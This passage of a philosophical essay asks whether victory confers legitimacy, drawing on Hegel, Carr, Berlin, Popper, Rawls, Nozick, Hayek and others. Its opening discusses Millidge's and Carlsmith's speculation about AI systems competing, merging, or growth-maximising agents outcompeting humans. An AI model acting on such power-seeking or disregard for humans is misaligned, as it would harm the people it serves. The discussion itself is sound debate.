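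Millidge thought this would happen only under several conditions, including that the parties meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Game theorists study this condition with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does.

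Over ten rounds it usually doesn't. Suppose the other player cooperates at first and after that copies whatever her opponent did in the round before. Someone who always cooperates with her earns 30 points, and someone who always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, which makes 14. (A player who knows which round is the last can cheat in that one and finish with 32, so cooperation is safer when nobody knows when the game will end.)

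Millidge also required the parties to be roughly equal in power. If one player is so weak that she has to cooperate whatever happens, the other can cheat her every time and collect 50 points. The Athenian envoys at Melos had said much the same, that questions of right arise only between equals in strength. Millidge's remaining conditions were that both sides can gain from dealing with each other, they can communicate well, cheating is possible and so needs policing, and nobody has unlimited computing power. The last condition matters because people follow rules like "do not steal" partly because they can't work out exactly when a theft would go unpunished, and a mind that could work this out would have less use for the rule.

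He was unsure whether AI systems would meet these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than others. They might merge, which would undermine any theory that assumes separate agents. They might read one another's thoughts so easily that cheating disappears, along with the virtues that guard against it. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples would have less to trade than two humans with many interests. He had no good answer about what people should do, but he suggested giving as many AI systems as possible roughly decent values, so that they have reason to band together against the others.

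Several commenters on Millidge's transcript thought he was hoping for too much. One accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and coalitions, but saw no reason why humans would be included. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, this commenter wrote, and a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished people who care about a friend for the friend's own sake from those who act like friends only while it benefits them, and cared only about the first kind of friendship lasting. A third mentioned how humans have treated other animals. That example is a strong reason not to rely on competition, because humans are the cooperative species in Millidge's story, and their cooperation has done little for animals too weak to bargain with them.

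Five months before Millidge spoke, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had given a gloomier answer in a San Francisco talk on whether goodness can compete. He worried that some bad values might have a built-in advantage over good ones. This concerned him more than contests that leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race between two countries. Those contests do great harm, but both sides want to stop, so they can at least try to reach an agreement.

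There is a reason to think they would not. Suppose an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips is competing with people who want to fill it with happy lives. Both need energy, factories and defences first. The people can copy whatever strategy works for the AI, then use what they win to create happy lives. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this the "strategy-stealing assumption".

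Carlsmith thinks it may fail against agents that value only growth, which he compares to locusts. When they arrive in a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one slightly faster. People who came to live there could not copy this without destroying what they came for, and neither could the paperclip maker, which wants the galaxy for paperclips. Those two can agree to slow down, because each would rather share the galaxy than see it burned in a race. The locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, because they want to burn resources in order to grow and have no other use for what they would save.

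The advantage does not have to be large. Type B in the calculation could be a society that can grow by 2 per cent a generation but spends half of that on schools, festivals and looking after the old. After 933 generations it has 1 per cent of everything. It might live happily on that if its neighbours left it alone, so a lot depends on whether whoever settles a place first can defend it with few resources. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that they could, but he is not. He also gives more familiar examples of the same handicap. People who refuse to lie or steal have fewer strategies open to them, and a society that protects its frail members has a weak point for enemies to attack.

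If bargaining fails, somebody has to stop such agents from appearing or from becoming powerful. That could mean a ban on creating them, and perhaps limits on reproduction, weapons and settlement in space. Carlsmith found this frightening as well, and compared it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce the limits could become a tyranny, or stagnate by keeping out newcomers. Supporters of effective accelerationism have a point about the dangers of central control, and Carlsmith took it seriously, but he still concluded that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on competition.

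He did not assume a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He thought people might come to feel about such a world as they do about wild nature, which has good and bad sides.

Both speakers judge the outcome by something other than who wins. Millidge hoped for minds whose values are good "by our lights". Carlsmith's examples of goodness included consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Carlsmith mentioned that a person could be content with the locusts by valuing strength and growth for their own sake, but he said he disliked that view and moved on. Someone could hold it consistently, but they would have decided that growth is good and would have to be disappointed if a slow and peaceful society won. The argument from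 humility would require them to accept that society too.

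## The Soviet Union and the judgement of history

Natural selection has no goal, so people who look to it for values have to supply their own. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that human history does have a goal, which is freedom. In his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), he borrowed a line from the poet Friedrich Schiller and described world history as the world's court of judgement.

Hegel was writing about states. Two citizens who quarrel can go to a judge, but states have no judge above them, so they make treaties and fight when the treaties fail. The only verdict they get is what later happens to them. This resembles the view of the Athenian envoys at Melos, but Hegel denied that the verdict is one of "mere might". In *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, he says that reason governs the world and that history is the growth of people's awareness of their own freedom. He thought that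 people in the ancient East knew only that one man, the despot, was free, that the Greeks and Romans knew that some people were, and that the Germanic peoples of Christian Europe learned that everyone is. He wrote that one people leads at each stage and that other peoples have no rights against it during that stage.

Hegel's standard is still freedom, chilling as that last claim is. A victory counts because it is supposed to bring more freedom, so someone who shares the standard can find that freedom shrank under a particular conqueror. Hegel trusted that reason would prevail in the long run, but that is a belief about how the world works and needs its own evidence. He also thought that philosophers understand an age only when it is nearly over, so he offered no help to anyone choosing sides in the middle of one. Kaufmann (1959), defending Hegel against his critics, complained that people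 know him largely through secondary sources and "a few incriminating slogans", and the line about the court easily becomes one of these.

Revolutionaries kept the idea of history as a court, without most of the theory behind it. On the night the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, Leon Trotsky told the moderate socialists who were walking out of the Congress of Soviets that they belonged on the rubbish heap of history.

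### Carr's case for explaining the winners

E. H. Carr, a British diplomat turned historian, spent some thirty years writing a history of the Russian Revolution and the state it produced. A reviewer in the Institute of Historical Research's *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr* found the fourteen volumes very dull but Carr's lectures on historical method very lively. The lectures became *What is History?* (1961), which has sold over a quarter of a million copies, according to the New Statesman (2019).

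Carr held that historians should explain what happened without judging individuals morally. He quoted a colleague who said that the historian is not a judge, "still less a hanging judge". Stalin was said to have treated his second wife cruelly, but as a historian of Soviet affairs, Carr was not much concerned by this. He also cited the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, who wrote that tribunals are for living and dangerous people, and that the dead have already faced the tribunal of their own day.

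Carr's best reason for not judging individuals was that blaming them excuses everyone else. He thought that Germans welcomed attacks on Hitler's personal wickedness because these spared them a judgement on the society that produced him. Praising individuals could do similar damage, since defenders of slavery used to point to high-minded slave-owners. Carr therefore wanted historians to judge institutions. They could condemn a slave-owning society without condemning each slave-owner, and they did not have to be impartial between "oriental despotism" and the institutions of Athens under Pericles.

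Carr had less patience with what he called the "might-have-been" school. Historians write about the Norman Conquest as if it had to happen, and nobody complains. When Carr wrote about 1917 in the same way, critics asked what would have happened if Russia had stayed out of the First World War, or if moderate socialists had led the revolution. He thought they asked because they had suffered from the Bolshevik victory or still feared it. He held that every event has causes and could have gone differently only if some of those causes had been different, but he did not believe in fate.

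This mattered most for collectivisation, Stalin's campaign to force peasants into collective farms. Carr pointed out that almost every historian treats British industrialisation between about 1780 and 1870 as a great advance. They deplore the child labour and unhealthy factories, but he had never heard one say that Britain should not have industrialised. He expected people to call him a cynic if he likewise treated the suffering caused by collectivisation as an unavoidable part of a desirable policy. His history stops in 1929, just as the campaign was getting under way. The comparison is awkward for British readers who condemn only the Russian case. Carr also acknowledged that the people who suffer may not be the ones who benefit. The Chinese labourers in Western-owned factories, he wrote, did not survive to enjoy whatever the Chinese revolution achieved.

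Carr came closest to the argument from humility when he denied that anyone has a standard outside history for weighing such costs. He compared words like "liberty" and "justice" to the printed part of a cheque, which is worthless until the rest is filled in. Someone has to specify how much liberty goes to whom, and the answer changes from age to age. He proposed "that which works best" in place of a fixed standard. He said history is mostly about people who achieved something, just as the history of cricket is mostly about batsmen who made centuries.

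Carr denied that this meant "what is, is right". The French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon condoned Napoleon III's coup after it had succeeded, and Carr sided with Marx, who condemned Proudhon for it. Carr also thought that historians may have to postpone their verdict, because some apparent failures turn out later to have achieved a great deal.

### Berlin's replies

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had started the quarrel in May 1953 with a lecture at the London School of Economics. He called it "History as an Alibi", according to a bibliography from Wolfson College, and published it in 1954 as *Historical Inevitability*. Berlin argued that explaining events by vast impersonal forces gives the people who made the decisions an excuse. Blaming someone assumes he could have acted differently. If the outcome was inevitable, nobody really chose it, and blaming Stalin makes no more sense than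 blaming an earthquake.

In *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's Philosophy of History*, Maar takes Berlin to believe that a causal view of history leads to a determinism so extreme that it rules out free will. Carr had a good answer to this, which was that criminologists study the causes of crime and nobody supposes that they must therefore think criminals innocent.

But Berlin's point about alternatives still holds, because Carr's own argument depends on them. To say that industrialisation required the harm done by collectivisation is to say that no gentler policy would have worked, and nobody can know that without considering what would have happened under one. People at the time thought the question was open. The Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin wanted to industrialise more slowly and let peasants go on selling their grain. His policy might have failed, but his defeat by Stalin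 inside the party does not show that it would have.

It also doesn't matter that the people who ask such questions often have a grievance. Carr joked that students with third-class marks will always like the view that examination results are a lottery, then admitted that finding the source of a belief does not disprove it. Students with firsts presumably have a motive too, since they would prefer to think that the examiners got it right.

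Berlin reviewed Carr's book in *Mr Carr's Big Battalions* (New Statesman, 1962). He set aside determinism and moral judgement and asked what Carr meant by progress. Carr had written that people can define the goals of progress only as they advance towards them, and can verify that the goals are valid only in the process of attaining them. Berlin replied that such goals are whatever turns out to have happened, so that "whatever occurs is good because it occurs". A minister choosing between two policies could not use this standard, because neither policy has had results yet. Berlin also asked who would sacrifice whom for the future, on what scale, and how remote that future could be. Marx could demand vast sacrifices because he had no doubts about where history was going, but Carr said he knew of no final goal.

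The review's most damaging charge was that Carr's historian picks the winner and then joins the winning side, on the theory that insight requires sympathy. Berlin countered that Joseph de Maistre, who loathed the French Revolution, saw some of its frightening aspects far more clearly than its admirers did. Vasily Klyuchevsky, a conservative loyal to the tsars, did not foresee that their regime would soon collapse, yet Berlin considered him a reasonably objective historian. Berlin was less willing to say the same of Mikhail Pokrovsky, a Bolshevik who had taken part in the victorious revolution.

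Berlin returned to moral judgement in 1969, in the introduction to a collection of his essays. A historian can write that millions of people were brutally killed, that they perished, or that the population of Europe fell. Berlin thought that none of these descriptions is neutral, and the last one plainly suits the killers. But a historian who withholds a verdict does not always take the victor's side. If the historian describes the killing fully and says who ordered it, readers have what they need to judge it. Carr's advice becomes partisan when historians who follow it also leave out the losers.

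### Popper and the rulers of tomorrow

Karl Popper had already named the doctrine that Berlin found in Carr. Popper, a philosopher from Vienna, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that he counted the book as part of his "war effort". Chapter 22 is about the moral theory of historicism, his word for the belief that history follows a course that people can discover and predict.

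Popper imagined a Marxist who supports the workers because they are bound to win, so their morality will be the morality of the future, and he adopts it now. Popper called this moral futurism, the view that coming might is right. Other people take their standard from the powers of the past or the present. Popper saw no difference in structure between moral conservatism, moral modernism and moral futurism, because each makes it impossible to say that the favoured power is wrong. A futurist may call a conservative a coward for siding with the people in charge, but the conservative can make the same charge against the futurist for siding with tomorrow's rulers.

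Popper noticed that many people who would never say present might is right are happy to let whoever prevails in the future judge. They forget, he wrote, that "the present is the future of the past". If whoever prevails later is right, then today's rulers are right too, because they prevailed over the people of a century ago.

A correct forecast does not change this. Suppose a man in Vienna in early 1938 is certain that Germany will annex Austria. His forecast is true and useful, because he can get his family out. But it gives him no reason to join the Nazi party unless he also believes that people should help whoever is going to win, and he would have to justify that belief. The belief is also odd, because if Germany will win whatever he does, it does not need his help, and if his help could decide the outcome, the victory was not certain.

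Marx had a better reason for helping the expected winner. He wrote in *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development, but can shorten and lessen the birth-pangs. If a change is coming anyway, people who ease it may spare others much suffering. But because this reason rests on reducing suffering, someone who expected the new order to be worse than the old would have the same reason to delay it. Popper thought Marx would not seriously have defended moral futurism if he had seen that it meant accepting future might as right.

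### Backing the winner in 1940, 1950 and 1992

Anyone who defers to the future must guess what it will be, and people tend to base their guesses on current events. In "Second Thoughts on James Burnham" (1946), George Orwell reviewed the forecasts of Burnham, an American political theorist and former Trotskyist. Burnham argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class. He wrote the book while Germany was winning the war, and he expected Germany to keep winning and not to attack the Soviet Union until after it had beaten Britain. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he seemed to assume that the Russians were already defeated. By the winter of 1944, when the Red Army was advancing, he was describing Stalin as a great man leading a rising empire.

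Orwell observed that Burnham predicted each time that whatever was happening would continue. He blamed this on the worship of power, which makes people believe that present trends will last. "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible," he wrote. Orwell himself predicted that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery was no longer a stable basis for a society. He gave no date, and the regime lasted another forty-five years.

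This is one man's record, selected by a hostile critic, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Orwell also granted that Burnham was probably right about a general drift towards oligarchy. Burnham later became one of America's fiercest anti-communists instead of backing the side he thought strongest, which supports Popper's point that people can expect a side to win and still oppose it.

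Carr's judgements also changed with events. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, which he finished in the summer of 1939, he discussed the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He called it the nearest approach in recent years to settling a major international issue by "peaceful change". He wrote that if the balance of power made it inevitable that Czechoslovakia would lose territory and eventually its independence, it was better for this to happen through talks than through war. Carr cut both passages from the second edition, published in 1946. In the new preface, he explained that he had removed two or three passages on controversies that time had put into a different perspective.

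Anyone could have objected to the agreement in 1939, because the Czechoslovak government had no seat at the conference and Hitler had already marched into Prague by the time Carr finished the first edition. Preferring a conference to a war is respectable, and authors do revise their books, but the main thing that had changed by 1946 was that Germany had lost. Yet Carr made one of the best objections to deferring to power in the same book. He wrote that a consistent realism leaves out things that political thinking needs, including "a right of moral judgment" and a ground for action.

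Someone who accepts whoever is winning would have had to believe in the summer of 1940, when France had fallen and Stalin had a pact with Hitler, that the Nazi order deserved acceptance. By 1950, Soviet troops were in Berlin, communists had taken China, and the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. He would then have had to believe in one-party rule and central planning, unless he thought the Americans were winning, and his rule gives him no way to tell which side was. In early 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, he would have believed in contested elections and markets.

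Collectivisation led to a famine that killed more than five million people in 1932 and 1933. If someone who judges legitimacy by who wins backs the Soviet Union in 1950, he has to call those deaths necessary for progress, and in 1992 he has to call them a crime or a waste. He may have learned more about the famine in the meantime, but he changed his mind because the Soviet Union collapsed.

He could reply that scientists also change their minds when new results come in. The Soviet collapse did suggest that central planning worked badly over the long run, which is a reason to doubt that the peasants' deaths achieved what Stalin promised. But it isn't evidence about whether it is wrong to take a starving family's grain, and it counts against Stalin only for someone who already has a view about what was worth achieving and how many deaths, if any, that could justify.

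He could not settle the question by waiting for the final result, because no result is final. Defenders of the Mandate of Heaven had the same trouble saying how many years a dynasty must last. The German Reich that Bismarck founded lasted seventy-four years if counted from 1871 to 1945, and the Soviet order lasted just as long, from 1917 to 1991. Carr doubted that Bismarck's creation had worked well, since he thought it led to "an immense disaster", but a German in 1900 might well have thought it a triumph. An official whom the party sent to a Ukrainian village in 1932 to collect grain had to decide that week whether to take it, long before anyone could know how the Soviet order would turn out.

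### Explaining is a different job

Carr died in 1982, before the Soviet Union collapsed, but his view of history allowed later events to change historians' judgements. He said in 1961 that historians of the 1920s were nearer to an objective judgement of Bismarck than those of the 1880s had been, and that a historian in the year 2000 might be nearer still. He could have said the same about Lenin. The Soviet state turned a peasant country into an industrial power and did much to defeat Hitler before it collapsed, and a historian has to explain the successes along with the failure.

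His defenders can also say that explaining is a different job from judging. Wright, in *History as a Moral Science*, told American historians that most of them would be going against their basic training if they consciously brought morality back into their work. Sima Guang had also left readers of his chronicle to decide what was good and bad. A historian who explains without judging is not asking anyone to accept the winner.

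One of Carr's examples shows how the division of labour works. Jones, who has drunk too much at a party, drives a car with defective brakes round a blind corner and kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. An inquiry looks for causes that people can act on, such as the drink, the brakes and the corner. It does not have to sentence Jones, and mentioning the brakes does not excuse him. A court can deal with him later, and will do so better if the inquiry was honest.

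This defence covers only historians who stop at explaining, and Carr sometimes went further. If the inquiry had gone on to say that the benefits of motoring made Robinson's death acceptable, it would have been making a moral judgement. Carr made one too when he proposed to treat collectivisation as one of the harms that came with a desirable policy. Motoring may be worth some deaths, and industry may have been worth some hardship, but anyone who thinks so has weighed the benefits against the harm. The fact that Jones survived the collision and Robinson did not is irrelevant to that calculation.

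## Elections and markets: contests that do give the winner a claim

An election has a closing date and a count, while nobody can say when the verdict of history is final. People who voted for the losing candidate usually accept that the winner has a right to take office, even if they think the voters made a bad mistake. Many people similarly think that a shopkeeper has a right to the money earned from willing customers. If these views are right, winning a contest can give the winner a rightful claim as well as power.

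Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains how a result can be fair because of the way people reached it. He begins with a group dividing a cake, who agree that equal slices would be fair. They let one person cut and take the last slice, and since he wants as much cake as he can get, he cuts equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because people know the right result before they start and the procedure is sure to produce it. People also know what a criminal trial should do, which is convict the defendant only if she committed the crime. But a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent woman, so Rawls calls a trial imperfect procedural justice.

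Gambling is different because no particular result is the right one. Rawls thinks that if people willingly make a series of fair bets, on which nobody can expect to gain on average, and nobody cheats, the final distribution of the money is fair whatever it is. He calls this pure procedural justice. Suppose 1,024 people each bring £100 of their own money to a hall and toss coins in pairs, with the loser of each toss handing over everything. After ten rounds, one woman has £102,400. She has a right to it, and a loser who took back his £100 would be stealing. But her win isn't evidence of skill or merit, because somebody was bound to win ten tosses in a row.

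Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure for its result to be fair. Almost any distribution of money *could* have come from fair gambling, so that possibility doesn't show that a distribution is fair. A thief who robs 1,023 people of £100 each can't defend himself by saying that they might have lost it to him at coin-tossing.

### What an election gives the winner

Suppose the highlanders in the invented civil war had won a fair election with 52 per cent of the vote instead of taking up arms. The pharmacist in the capital voted against them, but she must grant them the right to govern that she denied to the conquering army. If they raise the tax on medicines, it would be wrong for her to hide her sales, even if she were sure of getting away with it.

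The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), gives one reason for letting the majority decide. When one of several conflicting opinions has to prevail, it is less wasteful to find out which has more support "by counting numbers than by fighting". Drawing lots is also less wasteful than fighting, but majority rule responds to what people want while treating them all as equals, including those who lose. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only method that gives a result for every set of votes (possibly a tie), ignores who cast which vote, favours neither option in advance, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

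The highlanders have won only the powers of the office, and only until the end of the term. Hayek thought that a majority gets its authority from principles the minority also accepts, so it has no right to decide for itself how far its power extends. The pharmacist keeps her vote, her property, her access to the courts and her freedom to campaign against the government. No majority can authorise anyone to shoot prisoners. If the government cancels the next election, she no longer has her reason for accepting the result of the last one.

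She also doesn't have to change her mind about the highlanders. Hayek wrote that a person may have profound respect for the convention that the majority decides "and yet very little for the wisdom of the majority". He thought majority decisions would have no value if nobody could change them by persuasion.

As with gambling, an election gives the winner a claim only if it takes place. If the highlanders had seized the capital when polls gave them 60 per cent, they could not have claimed the right that winning a vote would have given them. Even a real election settles only who holds the office. Rawls compared lawmaking under a constitution to a trial, because even the best procedure people can find sometimes produces unjust results. If a jury acquits a guilty man, he has a right to go home, but his victim can still say that he did it.

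An election can also be evidence of merit, under conditions that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. If one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it, a majority of three voters is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a very large electorate is almost certain to be right. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and a very large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. A landslide therefore suggests that the winner was the better choice only if voters are better than chance at recognising good governments, and we can't tell whether they are from the landslide itself. Voters also have to judge independently, and people who all watch the same television channel may not.

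### How the order of the votes can pick the winner

May's proof covers only two options. Condorcet found that with three, a majority may have no consistent preference. Suppose a three-member council must choose whether to build an archive (A), a bath-house (B) or a clinic (C) on an empty plot.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
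| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one, as in rock-paper-scissors. The council decides to vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third.

- If it starts with A against B, A survives and then loses to C, so the town gets a clinic.
- If it starts with B against C, B survives and then loses to A, so the town gets an archive.
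- If it starts with C against A, C survives and then loses to B, so the town gets a bath-house.

If the councillors vote sincerely, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides what the town gets, although nobody has cheated or changed their mind. But Ana, who likes the clinic least, could stop it from winning under the first of these orders by voting for the bath-house over the archive in the opening round, because the bath-house would then beat the clinic. The result would then depend partly on which councillor had thought ahead.

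The rules can matter even when there is no cycle. GISME's *Want Political Collaboration?* points out that the winner of most American elections needs only more votes than the next person, not a majority. Suppose 40 voters want candidate A, 35 want B and 25 want C, and all of C's supporters prefer B to A. A wins under this rule, but B would beat A by 60 to 40 in a run-off. Whichever of them won would have a claim to the office if people had accepted the rule beforehand, but winning would not prove him the better candidate, because the same voters with the same opinions would have elected his rival under the other rule.

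Wars can work the same way. If army A can beat army B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, then which army wins in the end depends on which two fight first.

### Wilt Chamberlain's $250,000

The best-known argument that people are entitled to what they win in a market comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He asks readers to start from whatever distribution of wealth they think is just, perhaps equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to a home game. Fans cheerfully drop their quarters into a box with his name on it. Over the season a million people come, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has.

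Nozick asks what could be unjust about this. The fans had a right to their money and chose to give some of it to Chamberlain, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. A government could preserve the original distribution only by continually forbidding such payments or taking the money back.

On Nozick's account, Chamberlain has a right to the $250,000 because the previous owners gave it to him, just as the woman in the hall has a right to her £102,400. Nozick does not say that Chamberlain deserves the money, so Chamberlain's luck in being over seven feet tall is no objection.

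But critics have also objected that Nozick assumes a very strong kind of ownership. If the original distribution came with a 30 per cent income tax, fans could still pay to see Chamberlain, and he would keep $175,000. Nozick's argument works only if ownership is so complete that taxing it is wrong, which supporters of redistribution deny. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people who stayed at home do lose something, because what they can do with their own share depends partly on what others have. Someone much richer can outbid them for houses and gain power over them and their children. Nozick could answer that nobody has a right not to be outbid, but his example does not establish that.

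Nozick accepted that the starting point must be just, and that people who took their holdings by force or fraud owe compensation. By that standard, much of the world's land is not justly held. A landlord whose ancestors seized an estate in a war is, like Rousseau's victor, charging for something that was never his, even if every tenant has signed a lease willingly.

Chamberlain's fans also knew what they were paying for. Nguyen (2026), in *Is competition always the hero?*, describes how Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus, put larger engines on an old design instead of spending a decade on a new one. The change required new software, which Boeing did not adequately disclose to airlines or pilots. The airlines agreed to buy the plane, the 737 MAX, without facts they needed, so Boeing can't defend those sales the way Nozick defends Chamberlain's earnings.

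### Does the market reward merit?

Some economists have gone further than Nozick and argued that competition pays people what they are worth. In 1899, John Bates Clark wrote that where "natural laws have their way", each contributor to production receives what it produces. *On John Bates Clark*, by Fiorito and Vatiero, explains that Clark thought this mattered ethically because he believed that under perfect competition a contributor's product measures its contribution to society.

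In *The Ethics of Competition*, Frank Knight (1923), later a central figure in economics at the University of Chicago, rejected the idea that "'competence,' as measured by the price system, corresponds to ethical merit". What people can sell depends on their property and abilities, which owe a great deal to family and luck. Knight still held this view more than forty years later, when he wrote in *Abstract Economics as Absolute Ethics* (1966) that what a person produces is due much more to biological and social inheritance than to that person's past efforts.

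Knight also denied that satisfying people's wants is the final test of value. He wrote that people argue about tastes more than about anything else, and that deciding which wants are worth having is one of their hardest problems. A company that sells slot machines to addicts may produce a great deal by Clark's measure, but an addict who wishes he did not want to gamble would have good reason to question that measure.

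Knight thought of business as a game that mixes ability, effort and luck. Bee and Lazega (2024) describe his objections to it in *Frank Knight and the paradox of uncertainty*. Luck accumulates, as in gambling, because someone who wins early has more to stake later. Knight imagined a thousand men, picked at random from the population, racing from the same line for a single prize. He thought this absurd as sport, and thought it just as absurd to split the money evenly however they ran. If nobody knows enough about the runners to give the slower ones a head start, it is better to offer more prizes that differ less in value.

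Another fault of the game is that most people can't refuse to play, because a decent life is at stake. Knight wrote that to "play the game" had become the current version of accepting the universe, "and protest is blasphemy", and that the best a loser could do was "go out and die gracefully after having lost". He was mocking something close to the argument from humility, as he heard it in American business. But he did not want to abolish competition, and he expected purely cooperative systems to be less efficient. Scholars disagree about what he wanted instead. Bee and Lazega think he wanted a better game, in which workers would have more responsibility and people could choose not to play.

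Hayek defended the market with far fewer reservations, but he agreed with Knight about merit. He used "merit" to mean whatever makes conduct praiseworthy, such as the effort it took, and "value" to mean what other people gain from it. The market pays for value, including that of a fine voice the singer may have done little to earn. Hayek also mentions a pianist who reportedly said he would perform even if he had to pay to do so. He called it indefensible to claim that a free society rewards people in proportion to their moral merit. He also thought unsuccessful people would find life much harder to bear if everyone believed that a high income proved merit.

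Hayek's reason for not paying people by merit resembles "who am I to judge?". A judge of merit would need to know each person's skill, knowledge, feelings and energy, and Hayek called it a "colossal presumption" to think that anyone could. He thought it made no sense to call incomes just or unjust when nobody had decided what they should be, and he did not infer that the market's winners are better people. He wanted people to accept the market because it leaves them free to choose their work, and because prices show them how much others value that work. If someone disputes the importance of that freedom, the fact that certain people won gives them no other reason to accept the market.

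The claim that nobody decides who wins in a market is also doubtful, because legislators write the rules on inheritance, patents and bankruptcy, and these affect who ends up rich. Hayek himself said that the conditions a government controls should be equal for all. As a measure of value to others, the market also reflects only the preferences of people with something to spend. Nguyen reports that the fast-fashion company SHEIN made over £2 billion in the UK in 2024, 32 per cent more than in 2023, despite many complaints about labour rights and the environment. Its customers were evidently satisfied, but the workers who made the clothes had no say in those sales.

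Philosophers still disagree about whether competitions should give people what they deserve. Bennett (2025), in *What is Wrong With Winner-Takes-All?*, examines competitions that give a few top performers far more than the people who nearly matched them. Suppose two applicants for the last place at a famous university score 91 and 90 in the entrance exam, and the winner later earns three times as much as the runner-up. Even if the runner-up lives comfortably and the winner isn't especially rich, Bennett objects that a tiny difference in performance has led to a huge difference in reward. If the exam is supposed to give people what they deserve, it has failed, even though it ranked them correctly.

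Bennett's objection to winner-takes-all results does not apply to every contest. Bennett accepts that a winner-takes-all poker tournament can be unobjectionable if all the players have properly consented, since it need not aim to reward desert. Organisers may also have a good reason to concentrate the prize, as when there is only one job to give, but Bennett thinks a close runner-up can still have a fair complaint. Losing would matter less if there were many similar jobs elsewhere. Many theorists, including Rawls, reject desert as a standard for sharing out wealth, and Bennett concludes only that winner-takes-all results are wrong *if* the competition ought to reward desert. People have to settle what a competition is for before they can say whether its result is fair, and they cannot work out its purpose from the result.

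### When winning gives a claim

Fair elections and fair gambling share some features that help explain why the winner has a claim. Wars of conquest and races for survival mostly lack these features.

| Condition | Fair election | Fair gambling | War of conquest | Race for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People accept the rules beforehand | Mostly, by custom | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Entry is fair | Citizens can vote and stand on equal terms | People can play or stay out | The side under attack can't stay out | Nobody can stay out |
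| The prize is limited | An office for a fixed term | The stakes | Whatever the victor takes | Whatever the losers need to live |
| Losers can contest it again | At the next election | If they have money left | If enough of them survive | No |
| Losers keep rights | Votes, speech, property, courts | Everything they did not stake | Often only what the victor allows | No |

These are conditions for having a claim, but people may accept or reject a winner for other reasons. The conditions also don't matter equally in every contest. A gambler has no right to a rematch, but she could have chosen not to play. A voter can't opt out of the result, so the next election and the rights she keeps matter more. It is hard to say how many conditions a contest can fail before the winner no longer has a claim.

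The hardest condition for elections to meet is that people accept the rules beforehand, because hardly anyone has agreed to the constitution they live under. Hume argued that staying in a country no more shows consent to its government than staying on a ship shows consent to the captain's authority when a man was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Elections can still give the winner a claim if an equal vote and a real chance to change the rules make up for the missing agreement, but not over people to whom the state denies the vote. Ian Smith's party won elections in Rhodesia under rules that gave most Black people little or no say, so its victories gave it little claim to govern them.

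People disagree about this condition too. Hayek thought that limiting the vote to people over forty, or to income earners, would hardly violate equality before the law more than the usual limits do. A thirty-year-old excluded by such a law might reasonably ask why she should accept the result.

A war can meet some of the conditions. The Roman historian Livy tells how Rome and its neighbour Alba Longa agreed to settle a war by a fight between three brothers from each side, with the winners' city to rule the other. Two of the Romans died, but the third killed all three Albans, and Alba submitted. If the story is true, Rome gained some claim over Alba, though an Alban could ask who had given his leader the right to stake the whole city. If the same six men had simply quarrelled on a road, the survivor would have won nothing for Rome. Rome's claim came from the agreement, and there was no such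 agreement at Melos.

A race for survival meets none of the conditions. If an ice age kills everything in a valley except Huxley's lichens, the lichens have broken no rules, but the other plants never accepted any, and an extinct species can't compete again. The lichens may have a good claim to go on living, but they would have had it even if the other plants had survived.

Each condition is also a value judgement that people have to make before the contest. May proved that majority rule treats voters alike, but not that anyone ought to treat them alike. Someone who thinks a general should have ten votes will reject the count, and rerunning the election will not refute him, because he disputes the method of counting. A country could hold a referendum on its voting rules, but the referendum would need rules too. As with Kelsen's chain of laws, people eventually reach a rule they have to accept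 for some other reason.

Someone who took the argument from humility literally would have no view about whether consent, equality or limits on power matter. They therefore could not tell a fair election from a rigged one, and would have no more reason to accept the winner of an election than the winner of a massacre.

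## Experiments on how people come to accept a winner

After most elections, people who voted for the loser still obey the winner, and some come to like the winner too. A fair count or the winner's actions in office may have persuaded them, or they may just find it easier to live under a government they don't dislike. A poll that measures only approval can't distinguish between these reasons, but psychologists have tried to do so with experiments.

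### Liking the likely winner

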